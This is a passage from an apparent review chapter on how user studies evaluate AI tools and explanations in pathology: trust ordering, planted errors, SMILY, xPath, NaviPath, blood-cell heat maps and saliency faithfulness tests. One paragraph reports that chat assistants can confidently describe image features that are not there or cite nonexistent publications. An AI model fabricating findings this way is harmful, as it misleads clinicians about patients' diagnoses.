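The order in which users encounter errors can also affect their trust. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 pictures of insects and similar animals with labels from a simulated AI, 19 of them correct. Some participants saw all the correct labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first. Among people who had studied entomology, average trust was higher when the correct labels came first. This was partly to be expected, since the AI's record looked better to them for most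 of the session. But even after everyone had seen the same 40 pictures, those who had started with correct labels still gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. Of the 27 experienced participants who started with wrong labels, 11 said they had never trusted it. Novices trusted it whatever the order, probably because they could not spot the errors.

Real tools rarely make all their mistakes in one block, and a year of entomology courses is not equivalent to pathology training. Still, the British participants saw serious errors in their first and only case, and they might find it hard to trust an improved version. Having to confirm or correct every item may also have lowered their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that asking people to correct a model lowers both their trust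 in it and how accurate they think it is.

### Simulated output, planted errors or a later test

One remedy is to simulate a well-performing AI in a "Wizard of Oz" test, where a hidden person does the software's work. *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software* (Knoll, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) tested a tool for writing up medical consultations this way. Five general practitioners talked to an actor playing a patient while another clinician typed the "automatic" notes. All five found the notes valuable, and the test showed that notes had to appear almost immediately so that doctors could check them during the conversation.

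The researchers then gave the real software to five general practitioners for three weeks and 307 consultations. All five wanted to keep it, but the share of generated text they copied into their notes ranged from 13% to 97%. They always edited the text before using it and went back to manual notes in difficult consultations. The simulation had not shown how doctors would cope with the software's errors.

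A simulation would be easier in pathology, because an expert could fill in the report and mark the nerves in advance. Alvarado and colleagues could then have asked whether pathologists want such a report. But participants would be judging a tool that might never exist. They would also have no errors to catch, so the test could not show whether the marks help with checking the report.

Researchers can instead plant a known number of errors. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers reported 20 chest scans, half from a standard template and half from a draft that a language model had written from the original report. Half the cases had drafts with one to three deliberate errors. The median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with drafts. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38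 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 59 reports, the study could easily have missed a harmful effect of the planted errors. All three readers found the system easy to use, but they rated their willingness to recommend it 5, 9 and 10 out of 10.

Acosta and colleagues asked for these opinions only once, at the end, so nobody can tell how much the errors affected them. Asking after every case would solve this. If the average rating were 4.4 for reports without errors, 3.8 with one error and 2.6 with three, that would mean each error lowered the rating by 0.6 points, and 4.4 would be an estimate for the error-free tool. The researchers should randomise the order of the cases, given what Nourani and colleagues found. This design takes more of the pathologists' time, and the planted errors have to resemble real ones. A language model can write a plausible wrong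 sentence, but to misplace a margin line realistically, the researchers need to know how the image software fails.

The third option is to wait until the AI is accurate. The Digital Pathology Association's *AI-assisted skin pathology diagnosis* (2026) describes a study at this later stage, in which 16 French pathologists read 313 slide images with and without a commercial program. Median reading time for classifying lesions fell from 36 to 33 seconds, and confidence rose from 8.23 to 8.58 out of 10. The abstract concludes that the program does not compromise diagnostic performance but gives no figures for diagnostic accuracy.

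Waiting would also mean that developers discover late that an X confuses people or that nobody wants to draw border lines, when changes are more expensive. Even an accurate AI would still make errors during the test. If a report has 20 items and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of reports will be entirely correct. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found sentence errors in 11.0% of reports written by radiologists, compared with 12.3% of AI-generated reports.

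Planting errors in reports seems the best way to measure acceptability, because it shows both what pathologists think of the idea and how many mistakes they will tolerate. Researchers could test the interface in an earlier session, using a report prepared by an expert. The plan for a second study of the HeteroGenius tool, the Health Research Authority's *A Time and Cost Savings Analysis of an AI Pathology Assistant*, was instead to have pathologists write timed reports with the tool, with digital images alone and with glass slides. They would then complete the System Usability Scale and a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between hypothetical options. Such a survey can separate the effect of accuracy from that of other features if the options differ in accuracy, but respondents have to imagine the errors.

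### Thinking aloud with twelve people

A pathologist who gives a tool 2 out of 5 for ease of use may have been bothered by the X, the cursor or the wrong margin, and the developer can't tell from the rating which to fix. If pathologists think aloud as they use the tool, the developer hears each complaint when it arises. *Acceptance of New Technology*, a usability test of a fatigue questionnaire, points out that people who describe their thoughts afterwards may leave things out or distort them. In *Developing an Educational Website for Women With Endometriosis-Associated Dyspareunia*, also with 12 participants, thinking aloud revealed 23 of the 30 usability problems and interviews afterwards revealed the other seven, which supports using both.

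The method misses errors that pathologists overlook, because they won't comment on them. Alvarado and colleagues do not report whether the finished reports were correct, so we don't know how many of the AI's errors remained in them. Scripted tasks can also miss problems of timing. In *Integrating usability testing and think-aloud protocol analysis with "near-live" clinical simulations*, Li, Kannry and colleagues (2012) ran simulated consultations after think-aloud sessions and found that 71% of the uses of a decision aid began in the second half of the visit.

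Twelve people are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 12 participants, the chance that at least one encounters a problem is 97% if it affects a quarter of users, 72% if it affects a tenth and 46% if it affects a twentieth. *Older Cancer Patients' User Experiences With Web-Based Health Information Tools* cites the claim that five to nine people can find 80 to 90% of a website's problems. By the same formula, that is true only if a typical problem affects about a quarter of users. The calculation also assumes that the problem can occur during the task. A single squamous cell carcinoma can't reveal faults that appear only with basal cell carcinomas, and it is a sample of one for judging the AI's accuracy, however many pathologists look at it.

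Twelve people are too few to estimate how widespread an opinion is. If six disliked the pre-filled items, the 95% confidence interval for all pathologists would run from 21% to 79%, even if the 12 were a random sample. Alvarado and colleagues sensibly avoid percentages, but they mostly write "some participants" or "a pathologist", so readers can't tell whether a complaint came from two people or ten. The study also can't show whether skin specialists, who presumably report the most skin cancer cases, need the tool less than generalists, because only one specialist took part.

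## Interactive tools compared with a conventional slide viewer

Alvarado and colleagues gave their twelve pathologists only one tool, so nobody knows how they would have rated a different one. A small group can reveal more if each member uses two tools, because a strict rater will be strict with both. Researchers at Google and at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had already run such studies between 2019 and 2023. Participants strongly preferred the new tools, and they also seemed to work more accurately with two of the new tools. But the new tools differed from the old in so many ways that the studies can't show what the explanations contributed.

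### Searching for similar cases

Pathologists who are unsure of a diagnosis often look for similar images in textbooks or online. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, tested a program called SMILY ("Similar Medical Images Like Yours") that searches past cases for such images. A neural network converts the pathologist's image into 128 numbers, and similar images get similar numbers. SMILY then displays the 15 or so images with the closest numbers, along with their diagnoses. It does not propose a diagnosis for the new image.

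The images a network scores as similar often differ from those a pathologist would consider similar. A pathologist may care about one small gland while the search matches the connective tissue around it. SMILY therefore lets pathologists refine the search. They can crop the image to the part that matters, or pick good examples from the results, and SMILY then searches again from the average of the examples' coordinates. They can also move a slider for a concept such as fused glands. The sliders use the technique described earlier for finding a network's direction towards "browner" nuclei. If the image has coordinates *q* and the direction towards fused glands is *v*, a slider setting of +0.5 moves the search to *q* + 0.5*v*. In a blind check, pathologists saw more of the chosen concept with the slider than without it in 99% of comparisons.

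Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images on which other pathologists had disagreed. Each used SMILY for three images and a conventional search program for the other three. The conventional program was not a slide viewer but a grid of similar images, ranked by similarity, with no means of refining the search. Participants answered some questions after each image and others at the end, all on scales from 1 to 7:

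| Question, shortened | When asked | SMILY | Ranked grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How useful were the images for diagnosis? | After each image | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| How much effort did it take? (lower is better) | After each image | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Did it help you think through the diagnosis? | At the end | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Trust: is the system capable? | At the end | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Trust: is it benevolent? | At the end | 5.8 | 2.6 |
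| Would you continue using it? | At the end | 5.58 | 2.67 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The largest was for benevolence, which has no obvious bearing on whether a search program's results are right. The differences were larger on the questions asked at the end, when participants rated the two programs side by side, than on those asked after each image. The two sets of questions differ in content as well as timing, but the pattern would also fit participants who had decided which program they liked and rated it higher on everything.

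Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly. Cai and colleagues describe the result as a benefit in usefulness and trust "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", but the study was too small to rule out a loss. It produced 36 diagnoses with each program, and if about 60% of them were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 23 percentage points in each direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers decided the correct answer for images on which pathologists had disagreed.

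The activity logs support the ratings better than the diagnoses do. Participants went through an average of 2.6 further pages of results with the grid and 0.4 with SMILY, where they usually stayed on the first page and refined the search. They also used the refinement tools in a way the designers hadn't planned. When a search returned something surprising, they cropped out the feature they suspected and searched again to find out whether the program had made a mistake or detected something they had missed. This tests what influences the software, but nobody checked whether the participants' conclusions about it were correct.

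Refining a search can also mislead. When a pathologist picks examples, SMILY drops the patient's image from the search. Suppose, in two dimensions instead of 128, that the patient's image is at (2, 6) and the pathologist picks examples at (7, 1) and (9, 3). The new search starts from their midpoint, (8, 2), wherever the patient's image was. If both examples are Gleason pattern 3, most of the new results will probably be pattern 3 too, whatever the patient's image shows. Yet some participants felt reassured when each round returned more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. Cai and colleagues mention confirmation bias as a risk of refinement, and one participant worried about putting too much personal interpretation into the search.

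### A redundant attention map

Hongyan Gu and colleagues at UCLA developed a series of tools for reading slides. In *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021) watched eight pathologists use a program called Impetus to look for breast cancer in lymph nodes. Impetus measures how much each small patch of tissue differs in appearance from the rest of the slide, since unusual patches are more likely to be tumour. An attention map colours every patch by how unusual it is, and two yellow boxes mark the largest clusters of unusual patches.

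In almost every case, the pathologists started by zooming in on the boxes. They saw little point in the attention map. One called it "redundant", and another said the box was enough. Gu and colleagues explain that a box takes almost no effort to understand and makes the next step clear, whereas a map requires panning, zooming and remembering what the colours mean, and leaves the pathologist to work out what to do next.

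The pathologists understood that the software looked for unusual tissue, but they couldn't tell why it sometimes put a box on something they considered uninteresting, such as fat. The map didn't help with this either, because showing that the fat was unusual would only have restated the result. Gu and colleagues suggest letting the pathologist click on a region to compare it with samples from elsewhere on the slide.

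A second map, which showed the predicted probability of tumour, was more useful. The researchers intended it to show pathologists where the software needed correcting, but the pathologists used it as a second opinion after deciding that a region was free of tumour.

What participants said about training the software also differed from what they did. They could label regions as tumour or normal, and one pathologist was willing to do the extra work to improve the model. During the task, participants placed nearly all their labels on the recommended boxes, and only one person looked for other regions to label. When the software was wrong, they usually made the diagnosis by hand without correcting the software. A question about willingness to give feedback would have given a much more favourable impression.

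The pathologists also read four slides with an ordinary viewer called ASAP, but only to give them a point of reference. The paper doesn't compare accuracy or time. It reports that the researchers saw no automation bias, but without scored diagnoses they could easily have overlooked it.

### Tracing a tumour grade to single cells

Gu's team next built a tool for a more demanding task, grading meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours in adults (*xPath*; Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Under the guidelines, the grade depends on several criteria, including brain invasion, dead tissue and the number of mitoses (dividing cells) in ten adjoining high-power fields, each the area visible through a microscope at 400-fold magnification. Four to 19 mitoses make the tumour grade 2, and 20 or more make it grade 3.

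xPath shows its suggested grade at the top of the screen, above a list of eight criteria with the AI's result for each. An arrow marks the criterion that determined the grade. If that is the mitotic count, the pathologist can click on it to see pictures of the cells that the software counted, each with a probability, a confidence level and a saliency map. Clicking on a picture opens its place on the slide. The pathologist can approve or decline each cell, and xPath updates the grade. If it has counted 21 mitoses and the pathologist rejects two, the count falls to 19 and the suggested grade from 3 to 2.

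Pathologists already know the written rule that leads from the count to the grade, so that part of the explanation is faithful by design. Only the last step, classifying a cell image as "mitosis", depends on a neural network whose reasoning is obscure. The saliency map is meant to help explain this step. It uses Grad-CAM++, the method that later came first in Augsburg.

In the final evaluation, published in 2022 as *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath*, Gu, Liang and colleagues had 12 pathologists, eight of them residents, grade small cases cut from real slides. Each graded one case with ASAP, the conventional viewer, and between one and four with xPath. They got 17 of 20 grades right with xPath and 7 of 12 with ASAP. The researchers conclude that xPath made grading more accurate, but Fisher's exact test on these numbers gives a *p*-value of about 0.12, so chance could explain the difference.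 The comparison also favours xPath because faster participants had time to grade more cases with it and so contributed more of the 20 grades, with one resident supplying four.

Participants took longer with xPath, averaging 7 minutes 13 seconds per case compared with 5 minutes 56 seconds with the conventional viewer, because they inspected the AI's evidence in addition to their usual reading. Yet they reported far less effort with xPath. The published mean for effort, 0.91, can't be right, since the lowest possible answer was 1, but participants also rated the system's effect on their workload more favorably for xPath (5.83 on a scale from 1 to 7) than for the viewer (2.17). They may well have preferred checking the AI's evidence to the tedious search for tiny dividing cells, even though it took longer, but these results give a hospital no reason to expect xPath to save time.

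All three wrong grades with xPath were too low. In each case, the software had missed a feature and the participant had concentrated on the evidence it displayed. One said, "I got caught up in looking at the boxes." A trace from the grade to the evidence omits any cell the software failed to detect, so a pathologist can approve every listed item and still arrive at the wrong grade. Some participants avoided this error when the count was close to a threshold. One accepted 19 mitoses, searched further, found another five and changed the grade to 3. Participants rated their confidence in their accuracy with xPath at 6.00 out of 7, but were not asked the same about the viewer.

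### Saliency maps that missed the cell

Participants rated xPath's explainability 5.58 out of 7. The questionnaire defined explainability as covering how the criteria combine into a grade, what evidence supports each criterion and why the AI accepts a piece of evidence. A single score can't show which of these participants liked, but they also rated the components separately. The list of criteria received 6.50, the list of evidence 6.00, the saliency map 5.17, the confidence level 3.92 and the probability 3.83. xPath's built-in conventional slide viewer, which offers no explanations, received 6.08. The low ratings for probability and confidence level partly reflect small print that participants found hard to read, so they don't prove that pathologists have no use for such figures.

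Some saliency maps failed to show where the dividing cell was. Their colour was either scattered all over the picture or concentrated in the wrong place, and two participants found such maps confusing. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to the training data, in which pathologists had labelled whether each picture contained a mitosis but not where it was.

These maps may not have been wrong, however. A network trained on whole pictures might have learned to use something beside the cell, and a map that highlighted it would be faithful but implausible. The pathologist would then have good reason to distrust the detection, even if a mitosis was present. Altering the highlighted area and running the network again would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the study doesn't report such a test. The maps did help one participant see that the software may have mistaken neutrophils,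 a type of immune cell, for dividing cells. Causability refers to this kind of understanding, and the researchers could have measured it by asking all the participants to explain a set of false detections.

### NaviPath's directions and explanations

NaviPath, the team's next tool, helps pathologists find mitoses, which is only part of what xPath does. Gu, Yang and colleagues designed it around the way pathologists move from low to high magnification (*Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath*, 2023). It first marks squares of tissue about 2.5 millimetres across, then smaller squares inside them, 0.42 millimetres across (the size of a high-power field), and finally single suspected mitoses inside those. Each box is numbered by rank. Pathologists can use sliders to change how much the ranking depends on cell density, the estimated likelihood of cell division or the number of mitoses detected.

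The two larger kinds of box come with a short verbal explanation, which might describe an area as "very cellular" and "moderately likely" to contain mitoses. Each suspected mitosis has an explanation card with a probability, a confidence level and a saliency map, as in xPath.

Fifteen pathologists from two countries, 13 of them residents, each searched one scan with NaviPath and another with a plain viewer. The scans showed breast tumours from dogs, because a public collection already had every mitosis marked. Gu and colleagues measured precision, the share of cells reported as mitoses that really were, and recall, the share of real mitoses that participants reported. They also calculated how the AI would have done alone in the areas that each participant visited with NaviPath:

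| Mean result | Plain viewer | AI alone | Pathologist with NaviPath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Recall | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Time per scan | 10 min 27 s | not reported | 13 min 8 s |

The improvement over the plain viewer was large and statistically significant, but the differences between the AI alone and the pathologists with NaviPath were not significant. The difference in time was not significant either (*p* = 0.09). Gu and colleagues emphasise that participants saw more than twice as many mitoses per second with NaviPath. That figure counts every real mitosis in the areas they visited, whether or not they noticed it, so it measures how well the software chose the areas.

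Participants rated the usefulness of the verbal explanation 5.13 out of 7, the explanation card 5.87, and the boxes around single cells and high-power fields 6.53 each. Five participants said the verbal explanation helped them decide where to look first, but four ignored it and went by the rank numbers, which one of them found more straightforward. Only two of the 15 participants rated the verbal explanation below the midpoint of 4, so at least two of the four who ignored it gave it a neutral or favourable rating. They ignored it for much the same reason that pathologists ignored the attention map in Impetus, which was that they could already see where to look from a simpler signal.

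The sliders showed a similar gap between ratings and use. Participants gave them average ratings between 5.47 and 6.00 but generally chose a setting at the start and left it there, partly because moving a slider sometimes changed nothing on the screen. Low use doesn't always mean that a feature is useless, however. Participants considered the boxes for suspected mitoses among the most useful features but opened a median of only eight per scan, because a glance at a box was often enough to decide.

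Participants used the explanation card mainly when they were unsure about a cell. They found it useful but gave it the highest effort rating of any component, 3.00 out of 7. One participant took it as confirmation of a correct assessment. Another described being about 90% sure of a mitosis and becoming more confident when the AI gave a probability of 100%. That participant was responding to the probability rather than the saliency map, so the map, which is meant to explain the detection, may have contributed little to the card's rating of 5.87. The paper doesn't report how often participants opened the card or changed their minds after reading it.

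### What a comparison of whole interfaces can show

The table compares ratings, behaviour and performance with each tool. Impetus is missing because its study reported no such ratings or measurements.

| Tool | Self-rated usefulness, new tool against old | Observed use | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILY | 4.7 against 3.7 for help with diagnosis | Participants refined searches instead of turning pages | No significant difference in accuracy |
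| xPath | 5.83 against 2.17 for effect on workload | They checked the AI's evidence, sometimes at the expense of the rest of the slide | 17 of 20 grades correct against 7 of 12; 77 seconds slower |
| NaviPath | 6.43 against 2.79 for help with counting mitoses | They moved the image by hand once per scan instead of 95 times (medians) | Recall 0.61 against 0.18; 161 seconds slower |

All three studies also asked whether participants would use the tools in future. On this question, SMILY led its baseline by 2.9 points, xPath by 2.7 and NaviPath by 2.3. If willingness reflected accuracy, the order would be reversed, because SMILY produced no detectable gain in accuracy and NaviPath produced the clearest one. Three studies with different tasks and baselines can't establish a trend, but they show that participants can be much more willing to use a new tool even when it doesn't measurably improve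 their accuracy.

Where performance did improve, the explanations may have contributed little. A pathologist who switches from the plain viewer to NaviPath gets the AI's detections, a ranking, a quicker way to move around the slide, sliders and explanations all at once. Recall rose by 0.43 from the plain viewer to NaviPath, and the AI alone accounts for 0.33 of that. The remaining 0.10 includes the effect of the pathologists' own judgement as well as any effect of the explanations. This division is rough because the AI's score comes from the areas that participants chose to visit, but it suggests that the text and cards did not provide a large benefit.

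A better design would compare three versions of the same program: the viewer alone, the viewer with the AI's boxes, and the viewer with both boxes and explanations. Only the difference between the last two would show the effect of the explanations. That effect is likely to be small, so the study would have to be large. If explanations raised the share of correct grades from 80% to 85%, researchers would need about 900 independent diagnoses with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The xPath study had 20. Having the same pathologists read the same cases in both versions, some weeks apart, would considerably reduce the number needed.

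*Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (2026) describes a blind test that isolated one component of an AI tool, the software that decides which parts of a slide to examine. Pathologists made diagnoses from sequences of plain images selected by another pathologist, one of two AI programs or random sampling. Every sequence had the same number of regions, and the readers did not know how it had been selected, so any difference in their diagnoses could come only from the choice of images. A similar test of explanations would keep the images and the AI's verdict the same and change only the explanation.

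### Novelty, loyalty and weak baselines

The researchers gave the systems neutral names such as "Version A" or "system 1" to avoid influencing participants. But participants could easily have guessed which system the researchers had built, since one had AI recommendations and sliders and the other was a plain viewer. The xPath sessions also began with an introduction to the project's mission. As in Augsburg, participants may have wanted the project to succeed and given it higher ratings as a result. All eight participants in the Impetus study worked at UCLA's own hospital system. One xPath participant was also among the four pathologists whose requests shaped its design, and so was partly rating something they had asked for.

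Novelty can have a similar effect, because a new tool is interesting at first and participants have not yet run into its recurring problems, such as a saliency map that fails repeatedly. Novelty can also hurt a tool, because people are slow with unfamiliar controls. The extra time that participants needed with xPath and NaviPath might shrink with practice. None of the studies measured either effect. The researchers could have repeated the questions after several weeks of use, or given some participants an equally new and polished version with uninformative explanations, much as Papenmeier and colleagues did when they highlighted random words in tweets. If that version received the same ratings, the content of the explanations could not be the reason for them.

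The choice of baseline can also widen the gap. Seven of the 12 xPath participants said they preferred a microscope to reading slides on a screen, so the plain viewer was probably not the best conventional method available to them. Some questions also made it almost inevitable that the viewer would score lower. The xPath questionnaire defined comprehensiveness partly as whether the system could provide detections for several criteria, which the plain viewer cannot do. The viewer scored 2.83 for comprehensiveness, against 5.75 for xPath.

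### Assistants that answer questions

Since these studies, developers have moved towards assistants that pathologists can question in ordinary language. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, a 2026 review, gives examples such as asking for the mitotic count in a field or asking whether there are signs of cancer in the blood or lymph vessels. Such an assistant could let pathologists ask the software "why do you say this?", as the Dutch pathologist wanted to. Its text also appears only on request, so it doesn't compete for attention with a rank number on the screen.

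The same review warns, however, that chat assistants can confidently describe features that are not in the image or cite publications that don't exist. NaviPath's verbal explanations were crude, but they summarised scores that the software had calculated for that area. A chat assistant isn't limited to such scores, so its explanation may be fluent but have little connection with what produced the diagnosis. A wrong box is also easier to catch than a wrong sentence, because the pathologist can look inside the box. If an assistant reports tumour cells in a vessel without marking the place, the pathologist has to search for them.

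Much of the published testing evaluates the assistants' answers, not the pathologists who use them. According to *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and "copilots" in cancer pathology*, an early assistant called PathChat answered 78.1% of multiple-choice diagnostic questions correctly in 2024 from the images alone, and 89.5% when it also received clinical information. These questions list the right answer among the options, whereas a real slide comes with no options. *DALPHIN* (2026) compares assistants with pathologists, which helps to show how good the assistants are but doesn't test whether pathologists do better with one. In *Assessing the capabilities of AI-based large language models*, four pathologists rated general chatbots' descriptions of 12 tissue images without knowing which chatbot had written them. Hiding the source prevents loyalty to one product from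 influencing the ratings, but it is much harder to hide the identity of an entire interface. The pathologists also only rated the descriptions and did not rely on them for a diagnosis.

*TeamPath* (2025) presents an assistant that also looks for mistakes in pathologists' answers and reasoning, and acknowledges that there is too little research on how such models work with pathologists. *PathAgent* (2025) comes closer to testing collaboration. Its software examines a slide step by step, and pathologists can intervene at any point to choose a region, change the magnification or supply missing information. The more often they intervened, the more accurate the software became. This is good evidence that pathologists can help the software, but hospitals need to know whether the software helps pathologists. Measuring that would require comparing pathologists' own diagnoses with and without the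 assistant.

The assistant in *PathStream* (2026) might reduce the kind of error that participants made with xPath. It follows the pathologist's own path across the slide, comments on some of the views and combines the findings into a diagnosis. The pathologist decides where to look, so there are no boxes to fixate on. But the assistant can't direct the pathologist to a tumour in an area they haven't viewed. Directing pathologists to such areas was NaviPath's main strength. In the NaviPath study, three participants using the plain viewer all missed the same piece of tissue, which contained clusters of mitoses, while two of three using NaviPath examined it.

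An assistant records every question, so researchers could check whether pathologists ask for reasons mostly when the assistant is wrong. They could also switch off follow-up questions for a random half of the cases while leaving the assistant's first diagnosis unchanged. Any difference in the final diagnoses between the two halves would then come from the follow-up conversation.

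## Experts' ratings of heat maps for right and wrong blood cell predictions

When some of xPath's saliency maps missed the dividing cell, nobody could tell whether the maps were wrong or the network had used something else in the picture. Asking more pathologists would not have settled the matter, as a study of blood cells published in October 2026 shows. Its three experts mostly thought the heat maps marked the right places. The researchers deliberately included some wrong predictions, which the Augsburg team had avoided doing.

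### One hundred and fifty cells and five statements

Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, trained three small neural networks to sort white blood cells into nine types and averaged their outputs. Each image showed a single cell already cropped from a blood smear, rather than a whole slide of tissue, so the software did not have to find the cell. The combined system correctly classified about 99% of 3,205 test images from 16 patients. The researchers also made a Grad-CAM heat map for each network and averaged the three maps.

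Three haematopathologists, who specialise in diseases of the blood, then rated 50 images each. Of the 150 predictions, 15 were wrong, a much larger share than the system's usual 1%. For each image, the rater saw the cell, the heat map, the predicted cell type and the software's confidence, but not the true type, and rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement, shortened | Mean | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
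|---|---|---|
| The map focuses on diagnostically relevant regions of the cell | 4.3 | 86% |
| The highlighted regions are clinically meaningful for classification | 4.1 | 82% |
| Seeing the map increases my trust in the prediction | 3.8 | 68% |
| The map provides sufficient information for clinical diagnosis | 3.6 | 62% |
| Overall usefulness in clinical workflow | 4.0 | 78% |

The researchers set 3.5 as the lowest acceptable mean, and every statement met it. The mean of 3.6 for sufficient information is surprisingly high, because no haematologist would diagnose leukaemia from a coloured picture of one cell. The raters may have read the statement loosely or scored it generously.

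The researchers also break the ratings down by cell type. For basophils, eosinophils and neutrophils, 92% to 94% were 4 or 5, compared with 86% for lymphocytes and monocytes and 80% for blasts, the immature cells found in leukaemia. They sampled the images by whether the prediction was correct, but they don't report separate ratings for right and wrong predictions, although doing so would have required no new data. Readers therefore can't tell whether the maps looked less relevant when the software was wrong, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

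The only expert answers reported for wrong predictions concern trust. After the ratings, the researchers revealed the true cell type and asked whether seeing the heat map had changed the rater's trust in the prediction. Trust had risen for 130 images, stayed the same for 18 and fallen slightly for 2. But the paper also reports that trust fell for 9 of the 15 wrong predictions and held steady or rose for the other 6, and it calls those 6 cases false reassurance. These figures contradict each other, because trust can't have fallen for 9 wrong predictions if it fell for only 2 images in total. If the total is right, trust held steady or rose for at least 13 of the 15 wrong predictions.

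The timing of the question also makes it hard to isolate the map's effect on trust. Before they knew the true cell type, raters agreed that the map increased their trust for 68% of the images. Afterwards, they reported increased trust for 87%. By then they knew that 135 of the predictions were right, and they may well have given the map some of the credit. Trust can also fall because the rater has just learned that the prediction was wrong, whatever the map looked like. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to ask about trust before and after showing the map, and reveal the true type only at the end.

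### Three raters with no images in common

Mehmood and colleagues gave each rater different images to cover as many cells as possible. They acknowledge that this makes it impossible to calculate how much the raters agreed, because no two raters scored the same image. If one rater averaged 4.4 and another 3.8, the first might be more lenient or might have received better maps.

The usual measure for two raters, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

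*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement is important when most ratings are favourable. Suppose two raters see the same 50 maps and each approves 43 of them, or 86%, the share of favourable ratings for relevance in this study. They give the same verdict on 40 maps, or 80%. Two people who each approved 86% of the maps at random would be expected to agree on 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%, of them. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.17, so the raters agree little more than chance would predict on which maps are good.

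The researchers could have given all three raters the same 20 images and each rater another 30 that the others did not see. Each would still have rated 50 images, and the study would have covered 110 cells instead of 150. Little information would have been lost, because by the formula used for the Augsburg answers, even a within-person correlation of 0.1 would make the 150 ratings only as informative as about 25 independent ones.

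### What an expert can judge

Eosinophils, one of the nine cell types, have distinctive granules, and one rater commented that the attention on them was "exactly what I look for". Such a comment is good evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness, because the rater can't see whether the network used the granules. If the network had instead recognised eosinophils by a faint tint around the cell, a map that highlighted the granules would look just as convincing.

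Heat maps can also easily look plausible when the pictures are cropped. The cell presumably lies near the middle, so a soft blob there would cover it whatever the network was doing. In this study, an average of 95% of the heat maps' intensity fell inside the cell. The three networks' maps also overlapped considerably, and Mehmood and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had learned genuine diagnostic features, although networks trained on the same images can also learn the same shortcut.

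The researchers calculated nine measures of map quality, none of which involved changing an image and rerunning the network. They accept that expert agreement cannot establish faithfulness, and describe Grad-CAM as "an indicator of plausibility and a clinical communication aid".

### A deletion test

A deletion test measures faithfulness by removing the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and observing how quickly the network's confidence falls. Suppose a network gives a cell a 0.90 probability of being a lymphoblast, one type of blast. The tester divides the image into the nucleus, the cytoplasm, the neighbouring red cells and the background. No one knows that the network relies mostly on the background, which is slightly bluer in the leukaemia patients' smears.

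Map A ranks the nucleus first, followed by the cytoplasm, the red cells and the background. Map B ranks the background first, followed by the nucleus, the cytoplasm and the red cells. The tester removes the parts in each map's order and runs the network after every removal:

| Parts removed | Probability of lymphoblast, map A's order | Probability of lymphoblast, map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
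| One | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Two | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| All four | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve. Here that is the average of the five probabilities, with the first and last counting half, which gives 0.625 for map A and 0.325 for map B. Lower is better, because the model's confidence drops early if the most important parts are removed first. A random order would average 0.50 in this example, so map A does worse than chance. Yet a haematopathologist would probably rate map A 5 for relevance and map B 1. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a higher area is better.

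When a test removes part of an image, it is difficult to decide what to put in its place. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heat maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they blacked out the highlighted parts, the methods they compared scored between 0.346 and 0.358, hardly different from the 0.355 for a random order. This is probably because black patches are unlike anything in the training images, so they disrupt the network's predictions wherever they are. When the network skipped the highlighted parts instead, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. Which method came first also changed with the type of replacement. The network was right in only 57% of cases, and the ranking might differ with better networks. For tissue, Innani and colleagues recommend blurring the region or filling it with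 neighbouring tissue instead of a solid colour.

Part of this problem does not arise with whole-slide images. A system that combines tiles by multiple-instance learning accepts any number of them, so the tester can leave some out. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of heat map this way on ten pathology datasets. They removed tiles once from the most to the least important and once in reverse, then measured the area between the two curves. In the example above, map B would score 0.35 and map A −0.25.

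In the benchmark, maps of a model's attention weights were unfaithful in almost all cases. Integrated gradients was consistently among the best methods, although it had received only negative comments in Augsburg. The two results are not directly comparable, because the benchmark ranked whole tiles and the Augsburg pathologists looked at pixels within them. Still, they show that popularity with pathologists is a poor reason for choosing a method.

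### Randomisation checks

Randomisation checks, such as the scrambling test that the ESMO panel recommended, address the more basic question of whether a map depends at all on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) scrambled the network's weights, sometimes all at once and sometimes layer by layer.

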